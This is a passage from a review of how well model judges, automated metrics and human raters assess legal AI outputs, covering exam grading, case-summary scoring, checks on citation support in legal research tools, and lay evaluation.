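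There is some evidence that Maverick does more than always prefer the AI answer to the professor's. It ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above NotebookLM, as the professors had, and that simple rule cannot distinguish the two. But Maverick also placed every AI system above the professors' answers, as the rule would. The professors' own choices support that result for Gemini and NotebookLM, while the result for the nine other systems depends on Maverick's judgments. Agreement on the pairs where most professors preferred a colleague's answer would be a much better test, since the rule gets all of those wrong.

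### The same ranking but different grades

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) used cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They found that model judges and lawyers agreed on averages but agreed little on individual texts.

GPT-5.4 received the facts and the relevant national law in 22 cases on freedom of expression and had to assess whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. It did so under three prompts. One contained only basic instructions, one added a legal expert's step-by-step method, and one had the model derive a method from the Court's official guide.

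Three senior law students with extensive training in the Court's case law rated the assessments under an expert's supervision, with the Court's own reasoning in front of them. They checked whether each of four steps was present, rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5 (or 0 if it was missing), and rated how concise the whole text was. Three model judges, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, followed the same protocol.

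| Prompt | Comprehensiveness, students | Comprehensiveness, model judges | Conciseness, students | Conciseness, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 3.95 | 3.61 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Expert's method | 4.45 | 4.13 | 4.38 | 4.49 |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.92 |

On average, the students and the model judges ranked the three prompts in the same order on both measures. This agreement is modest evidence, because two random orders of three prompts match one time in six. On the individual assessments, the model judges were internally consistent but agreed only weakly with the students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

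Checking the predicted outcome could not have replaced grading the reasoning. The expert's method received the highest ratings, but its predictions agreed with the Court in 77% of cases, the same as a program that always predicts a violation. The basic prompt received the lowest ratings but predicted one more case correctly than the expert's method.

### Why the results differ

The four studies measured agreement in different ways and on different texts:

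| Study | Texts | Human graders | Reference for the model judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Exam answers by models of varying quality | Three coauthors with doctoral-level legal training | Professor's solution | Closer than each expert to the other two on 68% to 74% of answers |
| Nagl and colleagues | Exam case solutions by people and models | Five domain experts, three per solution | Expert's solution and a rubric | Correlation of 0.76, pass/fail kappa of 0.60 |
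| Salinas and colleagues | Office-hours answers, mostly about 50 to 155 words | 16 contracts professors | None | Matched the majority about as often as the best-aligned professor |
| Raina and colleagues | Assessments of human rights cases by one model | Three senior law students | The Court's reasoning | Same average order of prompts, weak agreement on single texts |

The range of quality in the graded texts probably explains much of the difference between the Swiss and the Strasbourg results. *LEXam* deliberately included weak models, and almost any competent grader can tell a confused answer from a good one. The Strasbourg texts all came from one strong model. The students found nearly every step present and gave average ratings of about 4 out of 5, so graders had only small differences in quality to agree on.

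The formula for a single grader's reliability, r = V / (V + E), shows how large this effect can be. If the Swiss experts' reliability is 0.70 and the variance between answers, *V*, is set to 1, the variance of the graders' errors, *E*, is 0.43. If the same experts graded answers with half the standard deviation in quality, *V* would fall to 0.25 and reliability to 0.25 / 0.68, or 0.37. Their measured agreement would be much poorer even though their skill was the same. A model judge's correlation with their grades would fall for the same reason.

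But a narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have made the model judges less consistent, and they remained consistent. The models may have rewarded features that matter less to the students, such as an explicit heading for each step. Model judges also shared a preference in the mock Thai bar exam, where most sided with the lenient examiners. The students may also have noticed legal weaknesses that the models overlooked, or their ratings may have been noisy. A lawyer would have to go through the disagreements one by one to distinguish between these explanations, because agreement figures alone can't.

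The kind of reference also matters. A professor's exam solution often lists separate points, and the *LEXam* prompt instructed the judge to give proportional credit for them, so two correct points out of four earn about half the credit. Comparing a text with the Court's reasoning is less mechanical, because the grader has to decide how much of a long argument about proportionality an assessment needs to count as comprehensive. Similarly, Nagl and colleagues found in *BenGER* that some of the disagreement between judge and reviewers arose when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference.

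Shared instructions can raise agreement too. The *LEXam* experts knew the judge's prompt, and the *BenGER* reviewers used the judge's rubric. Sharing instructions is sensible if the model is meant to apply a fixed marking scheme, but it gives less information about agreement with lawyers who grade by their own standards, as Hufeld's graders in Munich did. Even a model that is a good substitute for a lawyer following the scheme can miss everything the scheme omits.

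Answer length alone explains little about how much graders agree. The contracts answers were the shortest, but on three of the four kinds of question the professors agreed only slightly more than their preference for Gemini would produce. The *BenGER* solutions were much longer, and grading with a rubric and a reference solution still produced moderate agreement. Length may matter more when the grader has no reference, because errors are easier to miss in a long answer, but none of the four studies varied length and access to a reference separately.

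They also don't cover the situation closest to legal practice, in which practicing lawyers grade long answers and the model judge has neither a solution nor a rubric. The nearest evidence is the pairwise comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, where GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys much less than model judges agreed with experts on exam answers when the judges had a professor's solution.

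## Do automated scores of case summaries match lawyers' opinions?

Automated scores can be used to distinguish good summarizing systems from bad ones, but there is little reason to trust them on a single case summary. A summary should be easier to grade than an exam answer because the grader only has to check it against the court's decision, but most automated scores instead compare it with a summary that a person wrote.

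### What a lawyer needs from a case summary

A lawyer usually reads a summary to find out whether a case helps or hurts a client. The most important part is the holding, the rule of law on which the court decided the case. The lawyer also needs the material facts, those that affected the result, because a later court may decline to follow the case if the facts before it differ. The reasoning shows how broadly the holding might apply. The disposition is what the court ordered, such as dismissing an appeal.

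For *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues consulted two recent law graduates and a law professor in India, who gave a similar list. The three wanted a summary to cover the facts, both sides' arguments, the statutes, the earlier cases, the court's reasoning and its ruling. They were not satisfied with the headnotes, the short summaries published with Indian Supreme Court judgments.

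Some errors in a summary are only a few words long but can do serious damage. A summary may report the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the majority (a dissent) as the holding. It may present one party's argument as the court's view, or say that the court allowed an appeal that it dismissed. A lawyer who relies on such a summary may cite the case for the opposite of what it decided, whereas a wrong hearing date is usually harmless.

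Some benchmarks can't show whether a summarizer confuses a dissent with the holding, because they leave the dissent out. *RELexED* (2025) trained and tested a summarizer on SuperSCOTUS, a dataset of 4,058 US Supreme Court cases that supplies only the majority opinion as input. A lawyer who uploads a full decision also gives the system any dissent.

### Why a reversed holding can score well

ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Researchers usually report an F-score, which combines the share of the summary's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the summary.

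BERTScore allows for different wording. A language model, BERT, turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The program then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities.

Suppose that the reference reads, "The court held that a complaint made seven weeks after discovery of the fault was timely."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
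|---|---|---|---|
| "The court held that a complaint made seven weeks after discovery of the fault was late." | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| "The buyer acted soon enough in complaining almost two months after noticing the defect." | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The summary that reverses the holding scores higher than the one that gets it right. In a 400-word summary, changing the same word would lower ROUGE-1 by only 0.0025. BERTScore would penalize the correct paraphrase less, but it would probably also give the reversed summary a high score. The other 15 words are identical, and BERT tends to represent opposites such as "timely" and "late" with similar numbers because they appear in similar contexts.

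Leaving out the result also lowers a summary's automated score only slightly, because the final judgment takes up about 5% of the text in the UK Supreme Court press summaries that Shukla and colleagues used as references.

### Lawyers against word overlap

Shukla and colleagues asked three legal experts (the two graduates and a senior law professor from another university) to score summaries of five Indian Supreme Court judgments. The summaries came from seven methods that predate ChatGPT. Four methods copied sentences from the judgment, and three wrote new ones. Each expert scored all 35 summaries from 0 to 5, overall and on separate elements such as the facts and the ruling.

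The automated scores barely correlated with the experts' overall scores. The average correlation was 0.21 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, 0.13 for ROUGE-L and 0.07 for BERTScore. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.53 on average. With that much agreement, an automated score could correlate with the average of three experts' scores at up to about 0.88, so disagreement among the experts doesn't explain the low figures.

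The sample may be too small to show whether the scores match lawyers' opinions. The researchers calculated a separate correlation for each method across its five summaries, then averaged the seven results. A correlation based on five points has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. They also chose the five judgments on which the methods scored highest on ROUGE-L, which left out the weak summaries that should be easiest to identify with an automated score. The true correlation could therefore be zero or moderately high.

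Comparing the methods with one another gives a clearer result. The table shows the experts' average scores beside the ROUGE-L scores from a larger test on 100 judgments, on the assumption that the experts saw the fine-tuned version of Legal-Pegasus.

| Method | ROUGE-L | Experts' score for the ruling | Experts' overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSDR | 0.270 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| CaseSummarizer | 0.279 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
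| SummaRuNNer | 0.274 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Gist | 0.308 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Legal-Pegasus | 0.341 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| BART-MCS | 0.330 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| BART-MCS-RR | 0.311 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The experts' favorite method, DSDR, had the lowest ROUGE-L score, and their three least favorite methods had the highest scores. The rank correlation between the experts' ratings and ROUGE-L is about −0.8. The methods with the highest ROUGE-L scores also did worst on the ruling, the part lawyers need most. BERTScore hardly distinguished the methods, with scores between 0.842 and 0.851.

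The reference summaries probably account for part of the mismatch. ROUGE compared each summary with the headnotes that the Indian experts had already criticized. The three methods that wrote new sentences had been trained on thousands of those headnotes, so they may have scored well by imitating a kind of summary the experts didn't want. The experts also complained that these methods often left sentences incomplete, which hardly affects a score based on word overlap.

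### A model judge can do as poorly as ROUGE

A model judge can recognize a paraphrase and detect that "late" means the opposite of "timely", so it should agree with lawyers more closely. *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues, 2024) tested this on headnotes for Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions. The headnotes average about one twenty-sixth of the length of the decision and cite the statutory articles and numbered paragraphs of reasoning, called considerations, that support each point.

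The model judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared each generated headnote with the official one. It gave 1 to 3 points each for accuracy, completeness, clarity, articles and considerations, and a program converted the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Two lawyers, both coauthors, scored 189 headnotes the same way. Neither the lawyers nor the model judge saw the decisions themselves.

The judge's total scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the lawyers', the same as ROUGE-L, and were about 12 points lower on average. By category, the correlation was 0.30 for considerations and 0.27 for articles, but 0.07 for clarity. Rolshoven and colleagues conclude that model judges are more reliable on concrete, checkable elements than on the quality of the writing. Modern models nearly always write clearly, and this narrow range of quality may also lower the correlation for clarity, as with the Strasbourg assessments.

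The lawyers prioritized covering all nine language combinations over measuring how much they agreed with each other, so the highest correlation an automated judge could reach with their scores is unknown. But even if a single lawyer's reliability were only 0.5, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.71. Noise in the lawyers' scores is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the correlations aren't higher.

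The weak agreement matters for the study's main finding, that large general models write more legally accurate headnotes than smaller models trained on Swiss headnotes. The model judge gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 points and the best of the smaller models, Qwen2.5 14B, 31 points, while ROUGE-L put Qwen very slightly ahead. Both measures correlated equally weakly with the lawyers' scores, which gives no reason to trust the judge's scores over ROUGE-L. The lawyers' average scores for the two systems would be better evidence.

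A third lawyer read six of the decisions in full and found errors that a comparison of headnotes can miss. Claude's headnotes were readable but sometimes contradicted or oversimplified the decision. Qwen sometimes drew conclusions that the decision didn't contain. It also cited the European Convention on Human Rights where the official headnote had not, and the lawyer considered the reference relevant. A model judge that treats the official headnote as ideal would mark this addition down.

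Agreement isn't always strongest on the elements that are easiest to check. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models write appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that a model judge had also scored. The correlation was 0.77 for consistency of the verdict and 0.71 for logical reasoning, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. These results may not carry over to summaries, but they suggest that the low Swiss figure isn't typical of all long legal texts.

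### Ranking systems is easier than grading summaries

Model judges appear to do much better in a German study. In *CourtPressGER*, Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025) had models write press releases about decisions of Germany's highest courts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the releases from 1 to 10 on qualities including completeness, clarity and similarity to the court's own release. Three annotators, including one licensed attorney, ranked releases for 14 cases without knowing who had written them. Across ten system configurations, the correlation between Claude's average scores and the annotators' average ranking was 0.94.

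The ten configurations ranged widely in quality, from GPT-4o, whose releases came close to publishable, to early versions of Teuken-7B, a small model that the annotators almost always put near the bottom. Most measures can order systems that far apart. In the published averages, even the ranking by ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, has a correlation of 0.90 with the annotators' ranking of the same ten configurations. The judge's correlation of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that it understands the law.

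The ranking may also be biased because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts that told each system what to produce. Every system received the same prompts for a given case, so this would distort the ranking only if some systems followed Claude's instructions better than others. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge this concern and say the human evaluation was too small for statistically significant conclusions.

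More importantly, the 0.94 applies to system averages, so we may learn little from it about individual texts. In an invented example, three systems each summarize the same three cases, and a lawyer and a model judge score every summary from 0 to 10.

| System | Lawyer's scores for cases 1, 2 and 3 | Lawyer's average | Judge's scores for cases 1, 2 and 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7 |
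| B | 7, 1, 7 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| C | 1, 4, 4 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

The lawyer's and the model judge's average scores for each system match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. But system A's summary of case 3 reports the dissent as the holding. The lawyer gives it 3 points, and the model judge gives it 7 because it reads like A's other summaries. Anyone who used the model judge's scores to choose a summary of case 3 would pick A's over B's and get the holding wrong.

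Pooling all nine summaries gives a correlation of 0.55 between the lawyer's and the judge's scores, which hides much of the problem. That figure would look respectable in a paper, but it reflects only differences between the systems that wrote the summaries. Shukla and colleagues avoided this by calculating a separate correlation for each method. The Swiss correlation of 0.26 pools headnotes from three systems, so even this low figure may partly reflect differences between the systems.

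### When the human raters are the problem

A low correlation can also mean that the human scores are bad. Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) concluded this in *BriefMe* when they studied headings in US Supreme Court briefs, the documents in which attorneys argue their side. A heading sums up its section's argument in about a sentence. The model judge, o3-mini, scored headings from 1 to 5 using instructions based on legal writing guides.

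The researchers had planned to compare the model judge with people who held degrees in administration and law and worked in legal roles. They recruited these raters through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. The raters agreed little with one another, and some gave reasons so generic that the researchers suspected them of using AI tools.

The researchers had one of their own team, whom they describe as qualified, review every rating and its stated reasons and score each for fairness from 1 to 5, rather than measuring agreement. The ratings were shuffled and the reasons paraphrased to conceal who had written them. For headings as summaries, the model judge's fairness score averaged 4.6, while individual human raters' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. The gap was similar on a second task, in which models supplied a missing heading.

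The design can show that a human rating is careless, which a plain correlation can't. But it has no independent answer to compare with the judge's. The reviewer saw a score together with an argument for it, and a thorough argument can make a doubtful score seem fair, even after paraphrasing has hidden the model's style. The reviewer also belonged to the team that built the judge, and so probably shared the ideas about good headings that the team had put into the judge's instructions.

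The human raters were also a weak comparison. They earned about $13.70 an hour on average. To qualify, they had to choose the real heading over one from a different brief in at least six of seven questions, which often requires only recognizing the topic. The study therefore shows that o3-mini gave better-argued ratings than these particular raters, but it provides little evidence of how the model compares with experienced appellate attorneys.

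Woo and colleagues still rely heavily on the model judge. They used it to remove about 43% of the attorneys' headings from the summary task as too weak, and to conclude that GPT-4o writes better headings than Supreme Court attorneys. A safer test would have had appellate attorneys score a sample of headings before seeing any other ratings. The headings in the study are also written to persuade, and a persuasive tone that improves a heading could make a case summary misleading.

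### Checking one fact at a time

An overall score doesn't show a lawyer where a summary is wrong. Several older tools are meant to check a summary against its source, but they have worked badly on legal texts. One of them, SummaC, tests whether the source supports each statement. It gave the expert-written reference summaries in the Indian and UK collections average scores of only 0.49 and 0.37 out of 1, so Shukla and colleagues left it out of their results. On the German press releases, a similar tool, FactCC, scored all ten configurations between 0.49 and 0.51. It scored the configuration that the annotators ranked last slightly above the one they ranked first.

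Newer methods use a language model to split the source into separate facts and check the summary for each one. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) applied this to summaries of 200 Swiss decisions. Its model judges listed the facts and the steps of reasoning in each decision, labeled each as favorable, unfavorable or neutral to one side, and marked whether the summary included it.

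Comparing how much a summary covers of each side's facts can expose one that is accurate but one-sided. If a summary includes eight of ten facts that favor the defendant and four of ten that don't, it covers 60% of those facts but has a bias score of 0.4, the difference between 0.8 and 0.4. Cho and colleagues found that models summarizing as attorneys for one side covered the facts more selectively than models in neutral roles, even when the prompt asked for balance. A defense attorney preparing an argument may want such a summary but a court clerk would not, so a single reference summary can't represent both needs.

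*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) uses the same idea to help a human reviewer. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the transcript can be hundreds of pages long. The prototype extracts the key facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers, and marks whether a summary contains each one fully, partly or not at all. The reviewer can click on a fact's source to open the passage.

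The tool has one mode for choosing between two summaries and another for correcting one. In the first, colors show which facts both summaries contain and which appear in only one, and a list shows what both have left out. In the second, the tool also checks whether the cited passage supports each statement, and the reviewer decides what to change. For example, one summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited testimony confirmed the amount but not that the policy was life insurance, so the tool marked the citation as insufficient.

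Splitting a text into facts doesn't by itself account for their importance. If a court decision yields 50 facts and all count equally, a summary that reverses the disposition can still get 98% of them right. Farzi and colleagues propose letting users mark facts as vital, which would let a lawyer require the holding and the disposition. The tool also depends on the model that lists the facts, because a reviewer who works only from that list won't notice a fact the model missed.

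The prototype covers nine transcripts. Its description includes no test with lawyers, so it is unknown whether reviewers catch more errors with the tool or check only the highlighted passages. One of the three researchers works for Nextpoint, which also supported the project with a gift.

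## Can graders tell whether a cited authority supports the claim?

Software can confirm that a cited case exists, but someone with legal knowledge still has to read the case to decide whether it supports the claim. A reviewer can check a deposition summary against one transcript, whereas a legal answer relies on statutes and decisions that the grader often doesn't have at hand, so the grader may be unable to tell a worthless citation from a good one.

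Take the invented bakery case again. An answer claims that seven weeks is a reasonable time to complain, and it cites a court decision. The grader has four things to check:

1. The decision exists. A court issued it, and the name, date and reference number belong together.
2. The quotation is accurate. Any words in quotation marks appear in the decision.
3. The decision is still good law and binding here. No later court or statute has displaced it, and the court that hears the bakery's case has to follow it.
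4. The decision supports the claim. The court held that seven weeks was soon enough, and didn't merely report that the buyer had argued so.

An unsupported citation is a citation to a real authority that doesn't support the claim. It is harder to catch than an invented case because a search will find the authority, so a grader has to read it to discover the problem.

### How experts coded the answers of legal research tools

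*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed expert check of citations, a test of three commercial research tools for American lawyers. Each tool searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The companies had advertised this method as a remedy for invented law, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

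The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools failed on. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases and 22 contained a false premise.

Coders with legal expertise labeled each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the citations in the correct ones. A response was "grounded" if it cited valid and relevant authority for its key claims, "ungrounded" if it cited none, and "misgrounded" if it cited a source that didn't support the claim or didn't apply. For example, a response that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning. Incorrect and misgrounded responses counted as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded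 responses counted as incomplete.

| Product | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March 22 to April 22 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May 23 to 27 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March 22 to April 22 | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because so many of its responses were incomplete. Excluding incomplete responses, about 46% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

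The rates are per response, which favors short answers because longer ones contain more claims that can be wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. The rates also don't show how often a citation lacked support, because "hallucinated" covers both false statements and true statements with a bad source.

To test the coding, a fourth coder who had seen only the written instructions relabeled 48 of the responses. The new labels matched the originals for 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. This is good agreement for legal work, probably partly because the coders chose among three defined labels and could look up the law, while a professor grading an essay has to weigh many qualities at once. But the kappa is for the overall label, so it doesn't measure how well two experts agree on whether a particular source supports a particular claim.

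The products have also changed. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool after the test, and Magesh and colleagues say their results don't cover it. The percentages are more than two years old and a poor guide to the tools on sale today. The individual errors are more useful, because they show what a grader must notice.

### Errors that a search doesn't catch

Some of the errors were easy to verify. For example, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that doesn't exist, which anyone could have discovered by looking up the rule.

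Other errors would pass a text search of the source. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about the online game Second Life, the court described an announcement by the game's owner, Linden, that it would recognize "participants' full intellectual property protection". Westlaw's tool attributed this recognition to the court itself. The case is real and contains that exact phrase, so a program that matches words would accept the citation, and a reader would have to notice that the court was describing Linden's position.

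In another response, the tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of its holding. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but did not mention that the court had struck down the law in that case.

Whether an authority is still good law is a separate problem. Lawyers usually check this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case and flags cases that have been overruled. Lexis+ AI presented a car-search rule from *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled *Arturo D.* A citator entry for *Lopez* would show no warning, because *Lopez* is good law.

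The same thing happened in a trial question on abortion. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a different decision that describes the old standard and had a positive citator symbol. The symbol applies to the linked case, not to every rule the case mentions.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes the text first and then leaves out any citation that carries a warning flag. If so, this step removes the clue a grader would need most.

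### Comparing citations with a list

Reading every source is slow, so some benchmarks compare an answer's citations with a list of expected ones. *CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024) does this with US federal court opinions. Four models were given the beginning of an opinion and passages from the cases that the court cited in a later paragraph of analysis, and had to write that paragraph.

The scores included ROUGE, which measures word overlap, and two citation measures. One was the share of the court's cited cases that the model also cited. The other was the share of the model's citations that appeared in neither the court's paragraph nor the earlier part of the opinion.

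| Model | ROUGE-1 | Court's citations that the model also used | Model's citations from outside the list and the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 90% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 63% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 43% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.18 | 37% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o had the most word overlap with the court's text, as measured by ROUGE, and also the highest share of citations the court didn't use. Nagl calls these citations unsupported, but the measure doesn't test support, since it would also count a real and relevant case that the court left out. The finding is a good reason not to treat a high ROUGE score as a sign of sound citations. But it is weak evidence that GPT-4o was the least reliable of the four models, because the differences between them are small and GPT-4o was by far the best at citing the cases it should have cited.

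Access to the sources mattered much more than the choice of model. GPT-4o's share of outside citations rose from 6% with the passages from the cited cases to 71% without them.

A model's citation can match one in the original opinion and still be useless. In one opinion, the court cited *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber* for the rule that corporate officers can be liable for mishandling a benefit plan. Llama 3 cited the same page of the same case, but for a general definition of who manages a plan, which the opinion had already given, and didn't mention officers. The citation was scored as correct, and Hou and colleagues use the example to warn that high citation scores don't mean sound analysis.

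### Right answers with the wrong authority

Lists work better for exam questions on statutes, because an expert can often name the provision that decides the question. *GreekBarBench* scores from 1 to 10 whether an answer cites the right articles and interprets them correctly. The model judge gets a reference solution with the expected articles, so it doesn't have to find the governing law itself.

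The benchmark measures the judge with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of answering models, it calculates one p-value from the lawyers' scores and another from the judge's, each measuring how strong the evidence is that one model is better. The judge's score for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 give 0.72. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

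GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the two lawyers' combined scores was 0.72 with a plain prompt and 0.86 when the lawyers had also marked the passages in the reference solution that mattered for each score. The lawyers' agreement with each other was 0.85, but matching their combined scores is easier than matching one lawyer's. These figures are system-level, and none covers the cited-articles score separately, so they provide little evidence of whether the model can spot a wrong article in a single answer.

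A fixed solution also goes out of date. The Greek solutions follow the law as it stood in the year of each exam. If the legislature has since replaced an article, a judge that relies on the solution will mark down an answer that cites the current article.

Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, put 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exam to four models, five times each. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but not for citations. The models usually cited statutes anyway, and a program checked whether they had cited the governing provision. The table uses the criminal law results to show how often a grader who looks only at the final answer would miss a wrong authority. The last two columns are calculated from Liao's figures.

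| Model | Right answer, governing provision not cited | Right answer, only other provisions cited | Right answers that cite the governing provision | Wrong answers that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.4% | 27.1% | 34% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 27.5% | 18.0% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0% | 24.5% | 39% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 24.0% | 21.8% | 65% | 67% |

The first column includes responses that cite nothing, which is a lesser fault than relying on the wrong law. The second column excludes them, and the problem is still large. In civil law, 28% to 41% of all responses gave the right answer but cited only the wrong provisions.

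The last two columns show that right answers cited the governing provision about as often as wrong answers did, so a grader who knew an answer was right could infer almost nothing about its authority. A model can also find the right article and misapply it, as happened in about a fifth of the responses from three of the models.

A grader also could not tell from the number of citations whether a response cited the governing provision. Among Gemma's civil-law responses with citations, those that included the governing provision averaged 2.34 citations and those that missed it averaged 2.27. On one question, Gemma chose the right option all five times but never cited the governing article. It cited three other provisions each time, and these were mostly different from one response to the next.

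Many of these citations seem to have played no part in reaching the answer. Liao added a sentence allowing the models to leave out article numbers they were unsure of. Before the change, three of the four models cited articles in 71% to 90% of civil-law responses. Afterward they did so in about 5%, and their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

The audit may overstate the problem for essays and memos. A model can solve a multiple-choice question by ruling out the other options, and the program counts a different but relevant provision as a miss. The four models also aren't the strongest available. But the audit is lenient in one way, because an answer gets credit for citing the right article even if it misreads it.

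Grading instructions can also lead a grader to miss citations that don't support the claim. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model judge to compare an answer's bottom line with an authoritative answer and ignore whether the retrieved sources support it. That instruction makes sense if another grade covers the sources. Used alone, the judge would pass every answer in Liao's audit with a correct bottom line, whatever law it cited.

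### Can a fake reference raise a grade?

A grader who doesn't look up citations may still give credit for them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in model judges, calls this authority bias. It tests for it by adding book citations, website references or quotations from famous people to an answer. The method comes from Chen and colleagues, who had tested whether fake references sway human and model graders.

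That work is early and isn't specific to law, where the effect could be stronger or weaker. Lawyers expect authority for every important statement, so a model judge that imitates them may well reward citations. But if every answer is full of citations, one more may make little difference. Nagl lists fake authority among the tricks that a method for grading legal answers should withstand, but none of the citation studies above measured its effect on grades.

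A direct test would use three versions of the same legal answer: one with a real supporting citation, one with an invented citation and one with none. Graders who give the real and invented citations the same score aren't checking the source. If they also score the invented citation above no citation, they are rewarding the appearance of authority. The test should include lawyers who can't look anything up, since they could be fooled too. The three versions would also have to match in length and confidence of tone, because either could affect the grade.

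### Which checks can be automated?

What each grader can do depends mainly on access to the source and to later law.

| Check | Lay rater | Model judge without sources | Model judge with the source text | Lawyer with a legal database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Yes, by looking it up | No, it can only guess from training | Yes, if the text comes from a reliable database | Yes |
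| The quotation is accurate | Yes, with the source | No | Yes, though a text search is safer | Yes |
| It is good law and binding here | Can see a citator warning but not judge its effect | No, its training may be out of date | Not from the text alone, which can't show later changes | Yes |
| It supports the claim | Perhaps a plain contradiction | No | Partly | Yes, with some disagreement |

These entries follow from what each check requires and from the errors described above. None of the studies tested lay raters on citations or measured how often a model judge given the source text agrees with lawyers about whether it supports the claim.

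Ordinary software can check whether a cited authority exists by looking it up in a database, and whether a quotation is accurate by searching for the quoted words. A language model is the wrong tool for the lookup. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), which tested models on the standard American citation rules, reports that one model invented a citation for an unpublished case even though its prompt contained the information needed for the correct citation.

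Software can help check whether an authority is still good law by retrieving citator warnings, comparing dates and flagging decisions from other states. A lawyer still has to decide whether a warning concerns the point at issue, since a later court may have rejected one part of a decision and left the rest intact. The absence of a warning isn't enough to show that an authority is still good law, as the abortion example shows.

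A model judge with the source text could first check whether each citation supports the claim, quoting the passage it relies on and marking doubtful citations for a lawyer. Nagl reports that model judges agreed fairly well with attorneys on the written yes-or-no criteria of Legal Research Bench, but that doesn't establish how well they check sources. Accepting unsupported citations would be the most serious error, because the lawyer may never look at them. Before relying on such a judge, a developer would need lawyers to read a random sample of the citations it passed as well as those it flagged.

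A cited source may support a sentence in a legal answer without supporting the advice the answer gives. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule does set that deadline for ordinary civil cases, but another provision allows 60 days if the federal government is a party. A model judge given only the cited rule will find that it matches the sentence, while a lawyer will also ask whether the government is a party.

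To test whether a judge checks that a cited source governs the case, the paper proposes changing the jurisdiction or the date while leaving the source in view. If a different rule then applies and the judge still accepts the answer, the judge is only matching the sentence to the source.

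## How do people without legal training judge legal answers?

Laypeople can say how willing they are to act on legal advice, but there is little evidence that they can tell whether it is legally correct. When they don't know who wrote the advice, they are slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's. They may be able to judge whether an answer is correct without legal training if they have an official answer to compare it with.

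### ChatGPT's advice against lawyers' advice

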